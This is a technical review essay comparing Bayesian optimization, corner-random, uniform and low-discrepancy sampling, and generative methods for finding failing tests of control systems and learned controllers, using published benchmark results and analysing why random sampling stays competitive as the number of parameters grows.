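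In the mountain car task, a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to climb out. The parameters are the car's starting position, starting velocity, top speed and engine power, and the location of the goal. To meet the requirement, which has the "A, or both B and C" form, the car must reach the goal quickly, or stay near its starting point and keep its velocity within bounds. Ghosh and colleagues tested one controller trained with PPO and another with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG).

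BO with separate GPs found far more failures than random sampling for both controllers, but BO with a single GP found fewer than random sampling for the PPO controller. Ghosh and colleagues attribute this to the single GP's estimate of the margin being so far off that the tests it recommended were worse than random ones. In terms of the earlier formula, the surrogate's hit rate q was below p, so each run it chose lowered the expected number of failures compared with a random run.

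The single GP nevertheless found much deeper failures than random sampling, with a mean worst margin of −0.39 compared with −0.04, so ranking the methods by their worst failure would reverse their order. Both results could be right if BO hit a few severe failures but spent most of its runs on tests that its poor model wrongly predicted would fail. However, the −0.04 may have a misplaced decimal point. Ghosh and colleagues print it as −0.04379, but they present the margins as further evidence that the single GP did worse than random sampling, which makes sense only if random sampling found the deeper failures. A value of −0.4379 would fit their argument.

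### A hundred sensor readings

For the braking car described earlier, Ghosh and colleagues ran BO on all 100 sensor readings and also in a compressed space, using random embedding. This means BO searches over a few numbers, and a fixed random matrix converts them into 100 readings. BO on all 100 readings found the most collisions, the results got worse as the compression increased, and random sampling found the fewest.

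All ten random searches must have found a collision, because their worst margins had a mean of −0.0067 and a standard deviation of 0.0011, and none of ten values can be more than three standard deviations from their mean. That many successes would be unlikely if p were much below 0.5%.

The collisions were also very mild. On average, the worst one overshot by 1.4 cm with BO and by 0.7 cm with random sampling. Errors in 100 random readings largely cancel out, which is probably why random sampling found only slight overshoots. BO can push many readings in the same direction, but probably stayed far from the worst case. If the car had time to settle at the reported position, a sensor stuck at 5.5 m would take it half a metre past the obstacle.

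Ghosh and colleagues say random sampling did badly because 250 runs cannot cover 100 dimensions evenly and because the samples are independent. Poor coverage can't fully explain the result, since the number of failures random sampling finds depends only on p. The result also doesn't show that BO can handle 100 parameters in general. This controller is linear, so the car responds mainly to sums of readings, and far fewer than 100 directions matter.

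### Smaller budgets and newer comparisons

With only 25 to 35 runs, BO did anywhere from barely better to nearly twice as well as random search. In *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2022) mainly tested a form of BO that can run some tests on a less accurate simulator that needs less computation, but they also ran ordinary BO and random search on the accurate one.

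| Task | Parameters | Mean worst margin, BO | Mean worst margin, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) | 7 | −0.0994 | −0.0980 |
| Mountain car | 5 | −0.0514 | −0.0418 |
| Lunar lander | 4 | −0.551 | −0.291 |

Ordinary BO also found more failures than random search on the mountain car and the lander. The difference on cart-pole was negligible, probably because failures were so common. Shahrooei and colleagues report finding 20 failures in 20 evaluations. The tests can shift the cart's position by up to 2 units, but the requirement allows it to move only 1 unit from the centre.

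*Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems* (Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri, 2024), a later paper by the same team, doesn't settle the question because it compares forms of BO only with each other, not with random search. The tests covered up to nine parameters and included several driving tasks. BO with a trust region found the most failures on three of the five tasks. On the lunar lander, a form of BO that favours the edges of the parameter ranges did best.

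*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) reports a newer result on a related problem, finding the controller settings with the lowest cost. In its cart-pole benchmark, BO improved faster than Sobol sampling on a small budget, and the best version of BO reached a significantly lower cost. The differences between acquisition functions were not significant. The result supports the idea that a GP can help on small control problems, but the size of the advantage may not carry over to falsification, where the goal is to find any failing case rather than the best setting.

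### When the simulator reports only pass or fail

A GP can still beat random sampling without a margin, provided that it has found some failures to learn from. The GP that Moss and colleagues fit to pass/fail results predicts a probability of failure f at every point. Each round of their method, Bayesian safety validation, chooses three tests:

- one where the GP is most uncertain
- one near the predicted boundary of the failure region, where f(1 − f) is highest because f is close to 0.5
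- one drawn at random from the region where the GP predicts failure

All three choices favour conditions that are likely in operation, although this preference fades over time for the uncertainty and boundary tests.

Moss and colleagues compared the method with uniform, Latin hypercube, Sobol and grid sampling on three toy problems, each a formula with two parameters. Every method had 999 runs. The table shows the percentage of tests that failed, and the last two columns are calculated from those percentages.

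| Failure region | Uniform | Latin hypercube | Sobol | Grid | Bayesian safety validation | Gain over uniform | Ceiling on the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large region | 34.2% | 33.2% | 33.5% | 33.6% | 58.5% | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| Two squares | 5.3% | 5.3% | 5.3% | 4.4% | 48.0% | 9.0 | 19 |
| Three smooth regions | 5.8% | 4.4% | 5.1% | 4.8% | 46.4% | 8.1 | 17 |

Spreading the tests more evenly did not produce more failures. This is expected, since an even sample puts roughly a share p of its tests in the failure region, as a uniform random sample does on average. Even coverage can still help estimate the failure rate. On the problem with three smooth regions, a GP fitted to Sobol points estimated the rate with an error of 0.8%, compared with 4.9% for uniform points and 0.1% for Bayesian safety validation.

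Moss and colleagues also tried the three kinds of test separately on the two squares, with 90 runs per search. When the GP chose only the most uncertain points, 4.4% of tests failed, about the same as with uniform sampling. When it chose only boundary points, 41% failed, but the estimated failure rate was off by 94%, because without exploration the search can concentrate on one failure region and miss the other. When it used all three kinds together, 30% failed and the estimate was off by 3.6%.

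Another experiment by Moss and colleagues shows how much the gain depends on the base failure rate. An agent that is unsure of its position has to find a lit area, work out where it is, and then stop at a target. The tests vary only its starting position. When failure meant stopping in the wrong place, 15% of tests drawn from the expected starting positions failed, compared with 41% of those chosen by Bayesian safety validation. When failure meant never stopping, the figures were 0.041% and about 9%. Changing the definition of failure raised the gain from 2.7 times to about 220 times.

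The most realistic test by Moss and colleagues uses a neural network that detects a runway in camera images as an aircraft lands. They varied the angle of approach and the distance to the runway in the flight simulator X-Plane, and counted a failure whenever the network missed the runway. Bayesian safety validation found 571 failures in 999 runs. They estimate that ordinary random sampling would have found about six, which suggests a nearly 100-fold gain.

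That baseline doesn't sample uniformly. It draws mostly from normal approaches, near an angle of 3 degrees, where the detector rarely fails. Uniform sampling would also test many unusual approaches and could find far more failures. Moss and colleagues designed the toy problem with one large failure region to resemble the detector's failures, and about a third of uniform tests on that problem failed. If the detector has a similar failure rate, uniform sampling would find about 340 failures, and the gain would be only a factor of 1.7.

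### Using the failures to retrain a policy

Retraining gives the tester a reason to collect many different failures. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta (2021), in *Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization*, used BO to collect failures and then correct PPO policies on four Gym tasks. Like Ghosh and colleagues, they fitted a separate GP to each clause. They removed the area around each failure from the search so that BO would look for failures elsewhere.

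In 200 runs, BO found an average of 174 failures on cart-pole, 80 on a swinging pendulum, and 41 each on a two-legged walker and the lunar lander. The experiments had no random baseline, so we can't tell how much BO helped. Random sampling might also have found many failures on cart-pole, where 87% of BO's runs ended in failure.

To correct a policy, Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta find the first state in each failed run that violates the requirement. They train a second policy to act safely from the states just before that violation, then adjust the original policy towards the second one's actions in those situations. On cart-pole this took 230,000 training steps in total, compared with 1 million for training a new policy from scratch with the failures included. According to the text, the corrected policies had no failures in another 200 BO runs, but the results table lists 89 failures for the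 pendulum.

On the other three tasks, the drop to zero is good evidence that the failures BO had been finding were gone. But it doesn't bound the base failure rate, because the 3/n rule applies only to random tests. Random sampling is therefore still useful afterward, even if BO found the failures used in retraining.

### What the wins have in common

BO beat random sampling most clearly on problems that a GP could model from very few runs. With six parameters, 200 tests amount to a grid with fewer than three values per parameter. A GP can learn from so few points only if the margin changes gradually across the parameter box. On the mountain car, the GP method did worse than random sampling when it modeled the combined margin, but splitting the requirement into clauses let it learn from few runs.

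The large gains also came where failures were uncommon under the baseline but BO could still find them. Bayesian safety validation found eight or nine times as many failures as uniform sampling when p was about 5%, but less than twice as many when p was about a third.

None of these comparisons included corner-random sampling. A box with five parameters has 32 corners and one with six has 64, so a tester with 200 runs could try every corner on the mountain car or the reaching arm and still have most of the runs left. If failures lie at the extremes of the parameter ranges, corner sampling might provide some of BO's advantage over uniform sampling without a surrogate.

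## What happens on standard control benchmarks with 2 to 40 parameters?

Researchers who develop falsifiers usually test them on a shared set of simulated control systems, and some of those experiments include corner-random sampling. Most of the systems are not learned robot policies. An automatic transmission, a chain of five cars, a fuel controller and an F-16 collision-avoidance autopilot follow conventional control rules, though neural networks control a levitating magnet and a steam condenser. The benchmarks are useful here because researchers run the same methods on dozens of requirements with the same budget.

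Most of these systems take inputs that vary over time, such as a throttle position. The tester turns each input into parameters by dividing it into time segments and giving each segment its own value. In the chain of cars, the lead car's throttle and brake each get 20 values over 100 seconds, so d = 40. The F-16 has no time-varying input, and its three parameters are its initial roll, pitch and yaw. The tester chooses the number of segments, so the same requirement can have 8 parameters in one experiment and 40 in another.

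### Two changes to BO and a method without a surrogate

Ramezani and colleagues compared ordinary BO with two modified forms. One of them, TuRBO, searches within a trust region:

1. Run the starting tests and centre a box on the one with the lowest margin.
2. Fit a GP and use an acquisition function to choose the next test inside the box.
3. If tests in the box keep lowering the margin, double the length of its sides. If they stop doing so, halve it.
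4. If the box shrinks below a set size, discard it and start again with a box of the original size.

A box that spans half of each parameter's range contains about a trillionth of a 40-parameter space, so the GP has a much smaller region to model. Ramezani and colleagues tried TuRBO with Thompson sampling, the lower confidence bound, and two versions of probability of improvement, one for a margin below 0 and one for a margin below −1.

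The other modified form, πBO, lets the tester state in advance where failures are likely. At step j it multiplies the acquisition value of each candidate test by

π(w)^(c/j)

where π(w) is the tester's probability density and c sets how much weight it gets. Ramezani and colleagues divided each parameter's range into quarters and weighted them 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, which favours values near the edges by four to one. The exponent shrinks as j grows, so a wrong guess gradually loses its influence.

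With many parameters, the prior may lose its influence too slowly. If the weights for separate parameters multiply, the prior initially gives a corner 4ᵈ times the weight of the centre when c = 1, where d is the number of parameters. With c = 10, the ratio at step 100 is down to 1.7 for four parameters but is still 256 for forty.

Line search draws a random line through the parameter space, searches along it for a lower margin, and moves to a new line after a few attempts. It does not fit a surrogate model. Ramezani and colleagues let the lines extend past the edges of the box, which makes the method more likely to test extreme values.

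### Results with 1,000 runs per search

Ramezani and colleagues made 20 searches per requirement, stopping each at its first failure or after 1,000 runs. The BO methods began with two tests per parameter. The baseline was corner-random sampling. The table shows the share of searches that found a failure and, in parentheses, the mean number of runs those successful searches took. The TuRBO column uses the lower confidence bound.

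| Requirement | d | Corner-random | Ordinary BO | TuRBO | Line search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission must spend a second in third gear | 10 | 100% (1) | 100% (54) | 100% (308) | 60% (376) |
| Gap between two cars must keep reaching 15 | 40 | 100% (1) | 100% (6) | 90% (104) | 90% (304) |
| Synthetic problem with a misleading margin | 2 | 100% (3) | 100% (24) | 65% (523) | 100% (60) |
| Magnet must settle after each change | 12 | 100% (83) | 100% (283) | 10% (415) | 80% (253) |
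| The same | 3 | 0% | 35% (230) | 15% (570) | 45% (400) |
| At low revs, speed must stay below 35 for 4 s | 8 | 100% (130) | 100% (165) | 100% (38) | 100% (13) |
| The same | 40 | 0% | 0% | 100% (242) | 100% (121) |
| At low revs, below 50 for 8 s | 40 | 0% | 0% | 100% (300) | 100% (127) |
| At low revs, below 65 for 20 s | 40 | 0% | 0% | 100% (225) | 100% (75) |
| States of an electronic circuit must stay in range | 4 | 0% | 100% (108) | 90% (124) | 100% (249) |
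| F-16 must not hit the ground | 3 | 5% (767) | 25% (685) | 70% (303) | 65% (530) |
| Transmission must avoid one exact gear sequence | 10 | 30% (621) | 0% | 25% (507) | 25% (568) |

In the first two rows, corner-random sampling found a failure on its first run in essentially every search. It did the same on a third requirement, that the engine reach 2,000 rpm within 40 seconds. A test should break that requirement only by giving almost no throttle the whole time, and few of the 1,024 corners would do that, so a randomly chosen first corner should not fail this consistently. The program probably always starts from the same corner, such as every input at its minimum. All three requirements plausibly fail if nobody touches the pedals, which is also one of the first things an engineer would try by hand.

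In the second row, ordinary BO averaged 6 runs to find a failure. With 40 parameters, it makes 80 starting tests before it fits a GP, so the failures must have turned up among those tests. TuRBO also had 80 starting tests, but its four versions averaged between 104 and 242 runs, so the two programs must have picked their starting tests differently. On easy requirements, run counts like these mostly reflect which starting tests each program happens to pick.

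TuRBO does much better than ordinary BO and corner-random sampling on the three low-rev requirements with 40 parameters. The car has to stay below a certain speed if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, so a failing test must gain speed quickly while keeping the revs low. Ordinary BO and corner-random sampling found no failing test in 60 searches each, while the four versions of TuRBO succeeded in 95% to 100% of theirs. Line search succeeded every time and needed fewer runs, an average of 75 to 127 compared with 184 to 359 for TuRBO, so TuRBO's advantage can't be credited to the surrogate alone.

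On the F-16, the four versions of TuRBO scored between 70% and 85%. Ordinary BO succeeded in 5 searches there and corner-random sampling in 1, a difference that could easily be chance.

The last row has the kind of flat margin described earlier, because a gear is either right or wrong. TuRBO scored between 25% and 45% depending on the version, but 20 searches are too few to tell those scores apart from corner-random sampling's 30%.

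### How the benchmarks were grouped

Ramezani and colleagues conclude that TuRBO outperforms the other methods on hard problems. But they classed a requirement as hard if corner-random sampling could not solve it easily, so that method could not have won on the hard group. Their main comparison has 13 easy requirements and 11 hard ones. An appendix adds 35 that nearly every method solved in every search and 3 that none solved, for a total of 62. Two appendix rows are identical in every column, so one is probably a copying error. The averages and counts below come from the published tables.

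| Method | Mean success, 13 easier requirements | Mean success, 11 hard requirements | Requirements solved in all 20 searches, out of 62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner-random | 100% | 9% | 48 |
| Ordinary BO | 97% | 16% | 47 |
| πBO, favouring edges | 93% | 40% | 47 |
| Line search | 91% | 65% | 48 |
| TuRBO, lower confidence bound | 79% | 80% | 46 |

By the last column, the methods perform almost equally. TuRBO does far better than corner-random sampling on the hard group but clearly worse on the easier one. Across the 24 requirements in both groups, TuRBO and line search each average 79%, which suggests that a tester would do about as well without a surrogate.

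The TuRBO row also shows the best of four versions, which nobody could have picked beforehand. The other three averaged 70% to 76% on the hard group. On one car-chain requirement with 40 parameters, the four versions scored 0%, 45%, 60% and 95%. The version that scored 0% targeted a margin just below 0, while the lowest margin was close to −1.

Corner-random sampling isn't purely uniform, either. With 40 parameters it never runs out of corners, so only half of its 1,000 runs are uniform, but with three parameters there are only 8 corners and nearly all of its runs are uniform. Three of the hard problems have three or four parameters, so their results come close to comparing BO with uniform random sampling. Ordinary BO scored higher on all three, with 25% against 5% on the F-16, 35% against 0% on the magnet and 100% against 0% on the circuit. On the circuit, nearly 20,000 mostly uniform runs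 found no failures, which puts the base failure rate below about 0.015%, yet BO needed only 108 runs on average. This agrees with the results on small learned controllers, where BO gained the most when failures were rare and there were few parameters.

### Where the failures lie

The number of parameters doesn't reliably predict which method will do better. TuRBO did well on the low-rev requirements with 40 parameters but struggled on a synthetic problem with only two, whose failures lie in and around one corner of the square. Over most of the square, the problem's margin directs TuRBO away from that corner. At the hardest setting, one version of TuRBO found no failures in any of its 20 searches, although 1,000 runs would be enough to test every point on a 31-by-31 grid.

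The location of the failures better explains which methods did well. Ramezani and colleagues examined the failing tests and found that the magnet's failures had at least some inputs at the ends of their ranges, while the low-rev failures with 40 parameters were nowhere near a corner or an edge. Corner-random sampling and ordinary BO, which tends to test the edges when there are many parameters, did well when failures lay at the extremes, while TuRBO did better when they lay away from them.

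One exception was the magnet with only three parameters. Its failures were still close to the boundaries, but they filled such a small region that corner-random sampling missed it every time.

Adding parameters to the same system can make failures either easier or harder to find. On the transmission, going from 8 parameters to 40 had these effects on corner-random sampling:

| Requirement | 8 parameters | 40 parameters |
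|---|---|---|
| After shifting into fourth gear, stay there for 2.5 s | 117 runs | 3 runs |
| At low revs, stay below 35 for 4 s | 130 runs | Never solved |
| Stay below a speed of 120 for 20 s | 5 runs | Never solved |

Judging by the formulas, the extra parameters matter here because they change the base failure rate. A single hasty gear change at any moment breaks the first requirement, so every extra change of throttle is another chance to cause one. To break the low-rev requirement, a test has to keep the engine below 3,000 rpm for the full 30 seconds, so every extra throttle value is another chance for the revs to go too high. If each random value had an even chance of keeping the revs low, six values would all do so once in 64 tests, but twenty would do so only once in about a million.

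Failures at the extremes may also partly explain an earlier BO result. Ramezani and colleagues describe a 2017 study by Jyotirmoy Deshmukh and colleagues, *Testing Cyber-Physical Systems through Bayesian Optimization*, in which BO did about as well as the evolutionary method CMA-ES on an older set of benchmarks. The study's version of BO searched a compressed space, like one of the versions Ghosh and colleagues tried on the braking car. When a point in the compressed space translates to values outside the allowed ranges, the method moves them to the boundary, so it often tests extreme values. We can't tell from the comparison with CMA-ES whether either method would beat corner-random sampling on problems of that kind.

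### Uniform random sampling at ARCH-COMP

The ARCH-COMP competition supplies the uniform random baseline that the previous comparison lacks. Its 2026 report has a column for uniform random sampling next to the eight competing tools, four of which build some kind of surrogate. According to Khandait and colleagues, ARIsTEO fits a simple time-series model, FlexiFal a decision tree and FalCAuN a finite-state machine. Two methods in the Ψ-TaLiRo toolbox fit GPs:

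- ConBO-LS takes 100 samples and then runs BO. It has to share its 1,500 runs among all the requirements for one system.
- Part-X, which fits a separate GP in each of many smaller boxes, may use up to 2,000 runs.

For 22 requirements with a fixed input format, the report gives results for uniform random sampling and both GP methods. Uniform random sampling succeeded in 170 of its 220 searches, ConBO-LS in 191 and Part-X in 198. The three methods scored the same on 14 requirements, with ten successes each on 13 of them and none on the other. These are the eight where they differed:

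| Requirement | Uniform random | ConBO-LS | Part-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission: speed stays below 120 for 20 s | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Transmission: low revs, below 50 for 8 s | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Transmission: low revs, below 65 for 20 s | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Fuel control: mixture recovers after a throttle jump | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Magnet: position follows a set course | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
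| Cars: one gap keeps recovering to 8 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Cars: all four gaps stay above 7.5 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Pacemaker: number of beats stays in range | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Uniform random sampling matched or beat ConBO-LS on 16 of the 22 requirements. Many of those ties don't test the surrogate. On 11 of the 13 requirements that all the methods solved every time, ConBO-LS needed fewer than 100 runs on average, so it usually found the failure before it had used its GP to choose any tests. Uniform random sampling did better on two of the low-rev requirements, possibly because of the shared budget. Part-X never scored below uniform random sampling, though its larger budget gave it a slight advantage.

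The two clearest wins for a GP are the speed limit and the throttle jump. Uniform random sampling found no failure in 15,000 runs on either. Part-X broke the speed limit after 30 runs on average, and ConBO-LS broke the fuel-control requirement after 102, which is almost as soon as its 100 starting samples were done. (The organizers' checking program did not confirm any of the Part-X failures on the fuel controller.)

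But both wins probably involve inputs near their extremes. To exceed the speed limit of 120, the driver needs to press the throttle hard and stay off the brake, and GLLMPro, which uses a language model to generate tests, did so on its first try. In experiments by Ramezani and colleagues, corner-random sampling needed about five runs to violate the speed limit with 8 parameters and about five to violate each of two fuel-control requirements. The competition results don't include corner-random sampling, so part of the GP's apparent advantage over uniform sampling may be achievable without a GP.

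Random sampling found failures of the low-rev requirements more easily in the competition. Uniform random sampling found a failure for each of the three in every search, after an average of 157, 472 and 327 runs, which implies base failure rates of roughly 0.2% to 0.6%. Corner-random sampling with 40 parameters scored 0% on the same three requirements. Its uniform half made about 10,000 runs on each without a failure, so the base failure rate with 40 parameters must have been below about 0.03%.

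The likely reason is that the experiments divided the inputs into different numbers of pieces over time. The competition lets inputs jump at most every five seconds, so each input needs only six or seven values over 30 seconds. Forty parameters would give the throttle and the brake about 20 values each. For these requirements, the number of pieces affected random sampling's success more than anything in the search algorithm did. TuRBO's most impressive wins therefore came on versions of the problem that a tester could have made much easier by using fewer pieces.

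### Neural networks that generate tests

Generative falsifiers train a neural network to produce failing tests directly. OGAN, whose mixed results against random sampling are described above, is one example. *ARCH-COMP 2024 Category Report* (Khandait, Formica and colleagues, 2024) gives results for two more recent ones and for uniform random sampling. Both newer falsifiers train from scratch during the search, so their run counts include all their training data.

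EXAM-Net starts with 40 uniform random tests and trains one network to predict the margin. A second network learns to alter random tests so that the predicted margin falls. It changes them as little as possible so that they don't all become the same test. A third network filters out invalid tests, and every tenth test is still random.

The other entry, OD, starts with 50 random tests, then uses a diffusion model to turn random noise into new ones. As the search goes on, it trains the model on tests with lower and lower margins. It picks half of its tests at random from those the model generates and the other half by lowest predicted margin.

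On the transmission, both found failures sooner than uniform random sampling where failures were fairly rare:

| Transmission requirement | Uniform random | EXAM-Net | OD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed stays below 120 for 20 s | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 (150) | 0 of 10 |
| Low revs, below 35 for 4 s | 10 of 10 (157) | 10 of 10 (61) | 10 of 10 (64) |
| Low revs, below 50 for 8 s | 10 of 10 (472) | 10 of 10 (119) | 10 of 10 (122) |
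| Low revs, below 65 for 20 s | 10 of 10 (327) | 10 of 10 (177) | 10 of 10 (119) |

With ten searches each, chance alone can make the mean number of runs differ by a factor of 2.5, so only the difference in the third row is well outside that range. But the differences in all three low-rev rows are in the same direction, and EXAM-Net's ten successes on the speed limit are hard to attribute to chance.

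The results for the car chain are more puzzling. On the requirement that the gap keep reaching 15, uniform random sampling found a failure every time, after 12 runs on average, while OD found one in only 4 of 10 searches. But OD begins with 50 uniform random tests. Random sampling's average implies a failure rate of about 8%, so those tests should have included a failure 98% of the time. EXAM-Net's average of 399 runs is also hard to explain, because its random start should nearly always have found a failure.

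The most likely explanation is that the teams set up this benchmark differently. Participants run the experiments themselves, and the organizers check whether the submitted inputs are within range and cause a failure. The GP results are easier to compare with the random column. ConBO-LS took 15 runs on average to find a failure on the same requirement, about as many as uniform random sampling should take, and it always found one within its starting samples.

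## Why does random sampling stay competitive as the number of parameters grows?

Although random sampling doesn't become good at searching large spaces, it stays competitive because extra parameters don't always make failures rarer and can eliminate most of what a surrogate model learns from earlier runs. How much a Gaussian process (GP) surrogate loses depends heavily on its length scale, and since 2024 several teams have argued that researchers had been setting it badly.

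### Extra parameters that don't matter

The 1/p formula implies that parameters that don't affect whether the policy fails don't slow random sampling down. Suppose a delivery robot falls over whenever the floor's friction is in the lowest tenth of its range and the load is in the heaviest tenth, so the base failure rate p is 1%. If the tester adds 38 parameters for wall colours and lighting that don't affect the robot's balance, p is still 1%. The problem then has 40 parameters, but its effective dimension, the number of parameters that influence the outcome, is 2.

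A grid is much less efficient than random sampling when many parameters have no effect on failure. Trying just three values of each of the 40 parameters would take about 10¹⁹ runs, and nearly all of them would repeat the same few combinations of friction and load.

Random sampling does get worse when the new parameters matter. Suppose a test fails exactly when every parameter lies in the middle 90% of its range. The probability p that a random test fails is then 35% with 10 parameters, 1.5% with 40, and 0.003% with 100.

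### Why past tests stop being informative

A GP predicts the margin of a new test from past tests that are close to it, and with many parameters hardly any are close. Take two random tests in a box where every parameter runs from 0 to 1. Each value has a variance of 1/12, so the squared difference between two values averages 1/6. Over d parameters, the squared distance between the tests averages d/6. With the squared-exponential kernel and a length scale of 0.5, the correlation at that distance is:

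exp(−(d/6) / (2 × 0.5²)) = exp(−d/3)

| Parameters d | Mean squared distance | Correlation at that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 1.67 | 0.04 |
| 40 | 6.67 | 0.000002 |
| 100 | 16.7 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

When the correlations are this small, the GP predicts its prior mean, with its full prior uncertainty, at almost any new point. A near miss lowers the predicted margin only in a small area around that test.

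When there are many parameters, running more tests barely helps a Gaussian process (GP) predict the results of untried ones. *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions* (Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi, 2024) calculated how much a GP with a length scale of 0.5 could learn from each additional test, using evenly spread Sobol points. With 18 parameters, the tests were practically independent of one another until there were about 3,000 of them. With 24 parameters, even 5,000 tests, more than most falsification budgets allow, were not enough to make a visible difference.

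Parameters that don't affect the outcome make this problem worse for Bayesian optimization, but they don't harm random sampling. Only friction and load affect the delivery robot's outcome, so two tests with the same values of both must end the same way. But if the GP uses one length scale for all 40 parameters, differences in the other 38 reduce the typical correlation between those two tests to about 0.000003. GP software usually avoids this by fitting a separate length scale to each parameter, because the GP effectively ignores a parameter whose length scale is very long.

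BO can work even when nearly all the parameters have no effect. Hvarfner and colleagues tested it on two standard functions with up to 1,000 parameters, of which only four mattered in one function and six in the other. Their version of BO, described below, came second on average. SAASBO, a form of BO that assumes at the outset that most parameters have no effect, did best, but it was too slow to run with 1,000 parameters. Low effective dimension therefore explains why random sampling may not get worse as parameters are added, but it doesn't by itself give random sampling an advantage over BO.

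Fitting the length scales can fail too. The software normally adjusts them in small steps, keeping the changes that make the GP fit the data better. If every correlation is practically zero, slightly longer length scales don't change that, so no small step improves the fit. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi, 2025) reports this failure on two simulated robot problems, with 888 and 6,392 parameters. The length scales started at 0.69, the default in a popular GP library, and stayed there for the whole search. On problems with 124 and 180 parameters, the software sometimes found longer length scales, and the results were satisfactory.

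### Random search or local search

On those two robot problems, BO with the default length scale behaved like random search. Papenmeier and colleagues measured the shortest path through all the tests, which is long when the tests are widely scattered, and found that it was as long for BO as for random search.

Hvarfner and colleagues come to what looks like the opposite conclusion. They prove that when a GP treats all its past tests as unrelated, expected improvement prefers to test near the best result so far. Suppose the lowest margin so far is u prior standard deviations below the GP's prior mean. The correlation ρ between that test and the next one must then satisfy:

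ρ √((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)) ≥ u

For u = 1, ρ must be at least 0.54. With a length scale of 0.5, the next test must then be within about 0.55 of the best one, whereas two random tests in a 40-parameter box are typically 2.6 apart. Hvarfner and colleagues found that even on a six-parameter test function, BO with a conventional length-scale prior amounted to a random start followed by 140 steps of local search.

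Both results can be right because of how BO software searches for the point that maximizes the acquisition function. It starts from random candidates, and in a box with many parameters, practically none of them are near the best test. The acquisition function is flat almost everywhere else, so the software returns one of its random candidates unchanged. Papenmeier and colleagues observed this with 100 parameters and length scales of 0.05 and 0.28, but not 0.5. When they also gave the software altered copies of the best tests as candidates, the search became local.

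In falsification, if BO turns into random search, it finds about as many failures per run as random sampling and wastes only its own computing time. If it turns into local search, the outcome depends on whether there are failures near the best of the early tests. Local search can do very well, as line search did on the 40-parameter transmission, but it can also use up its runs around a test that nearly failed without ever finding a failure. This may be one reason simple BO sometimes does worse than random search. *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Doumont, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier studies in which this happened on problems with more than ten parameters.

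### The pull towards the edges

A GP is usually most uncertain at the corners of the box because they are farthest from past tests. For d parameters, the average squared distance to a random test is d/12 from the centre and d/3 from a corner. With ten parameters and a length scale of 1, the typical correlation with a past test is therefore 0.66 at the centre and 0.19 at a corner. An acquisition function that rewards uncertainty, such as the lower confidence bound that Ghosh and colleagues use, tends to favour the corners.

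BO is pulled toward the corners only when the length scale is fairly long. If the length scale is so short that past tests give no information about the corners or the interior, the uncertainty is about the same everywhere and the corners have no real advantage. Hvarfner and colleagues use their proof to dispute the common belief that BO with many parameters inevitably wastes its runs along the boundary.

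Edge-seeking is strongest when the surrogate is a plain linear model, which predicts the margin as a weighted sum of the parameters. A straight line is always lowest at one end, and any error in its slope causes larger prediction errors farther from the centre. Doumont and colleagues prove that with such a model and common acquisition functions, the selected test always has at least one parameter at the end of its range. In their experiments with 124 and 388 parameters, the selected tests had every parameter at an extreme. With a GP using the squared-exponential kernel, at most half of the parameters were at an extreme.

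Hvarfner and colleagues point out that if the GP has a very long length scale for one parameter, it predicts nearly the same margin across that parameter's whole range, so the software may well choose a value at the edge of the range. This is harmless if the parameter really has no effect. But when there are almost as many length scales to fit as there are tests, some will come out long by accident, even for parameters that do affect the margin.

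How much edge-seeking hurts a search depends on where the failures are. In the earlier example where all 40 parameters had to be in the middle 90% of their ranges, random sampling would find a failure about once in 68 runs, while a method that always set at least one parameter to an extreme would never find one. On the control benchmarks, ordinary BO did well where failures lay at the extremes but found none on the 40-parameter transmission requirements whose failures lay elsewhere.

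### Margins that give no direction

Suppose the parameter space is divided into 100 equal cells. Every test in one cell fails, and every test in the others passes by the same margin. If the failing cell is equally likely to be any of the 100, the best possible method, which never tests the same cell twice, needs 50.5 runs on average to find it, while random sampling needs 100. In this case, no surrogate model can cut the average number of runs to the first failure by more than half, because each pass rules out only one cell.

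A method can beat this limit only if it starts with a good guess about where failures lie, as corner-random sampling does. After the first failure, a surrogate can also help by concentrating the search around it. But when p is small, the budget may run out before the first failure is found.

A trust region shrinks the search to a small box. This could help when the margin jumps, since the box may not contain the jump, but a box inside a flat region is just as flat as the region. Ramezani and colleagues suggest that shrinking the search gets around flat margins, but in their own results TuRBO, which uses a trust region, did no better than corner-random sampling on the requirement to avoid one exact gear sequence.

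Adding parameters can also make a useful margin insensitive to most of them. Suppose the margin is the car's closest approach to an obstacle during a run, and the tester divides the throttle input into 20 pieces. If the closest approach comes during the fifth piece, changing the last 15 has no effect on the margin unless it brings the car even closer later in the run. The run therefore gives the GP almost no information about most of the parameters. This doesn't affect random sampling, which doesn't use the margin to choose its samples.

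### Why low-discrepancy sequences lose their evenness

Spacing tests evenly helps when there are few parameters. If there is one parameter and failures fill an interval covering 1% of its range, 100 evenly spaced tests will always find a failure, whereas 100 random tests will miss the interval 37% of the time. With 40 parameters, dividing each range in half creates about a trillion boxes, and 1,000 tests can reach at most one in a billion of them, so no choice of tests can cover all the combinations evenly.

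In the Halton sequence, neighbouring parameters with large prime bases also move together. Parameters 39 and 40 use the bases 167 and 173. For the first 166 tests, parameter 39 takes the values 1/167, 2/167, 3/167 and so on, while parameter 40 takes 1/173, 2/173, 3/173. The two values never differ by more than 0.035, so the tests lie almost on a diagonal line.

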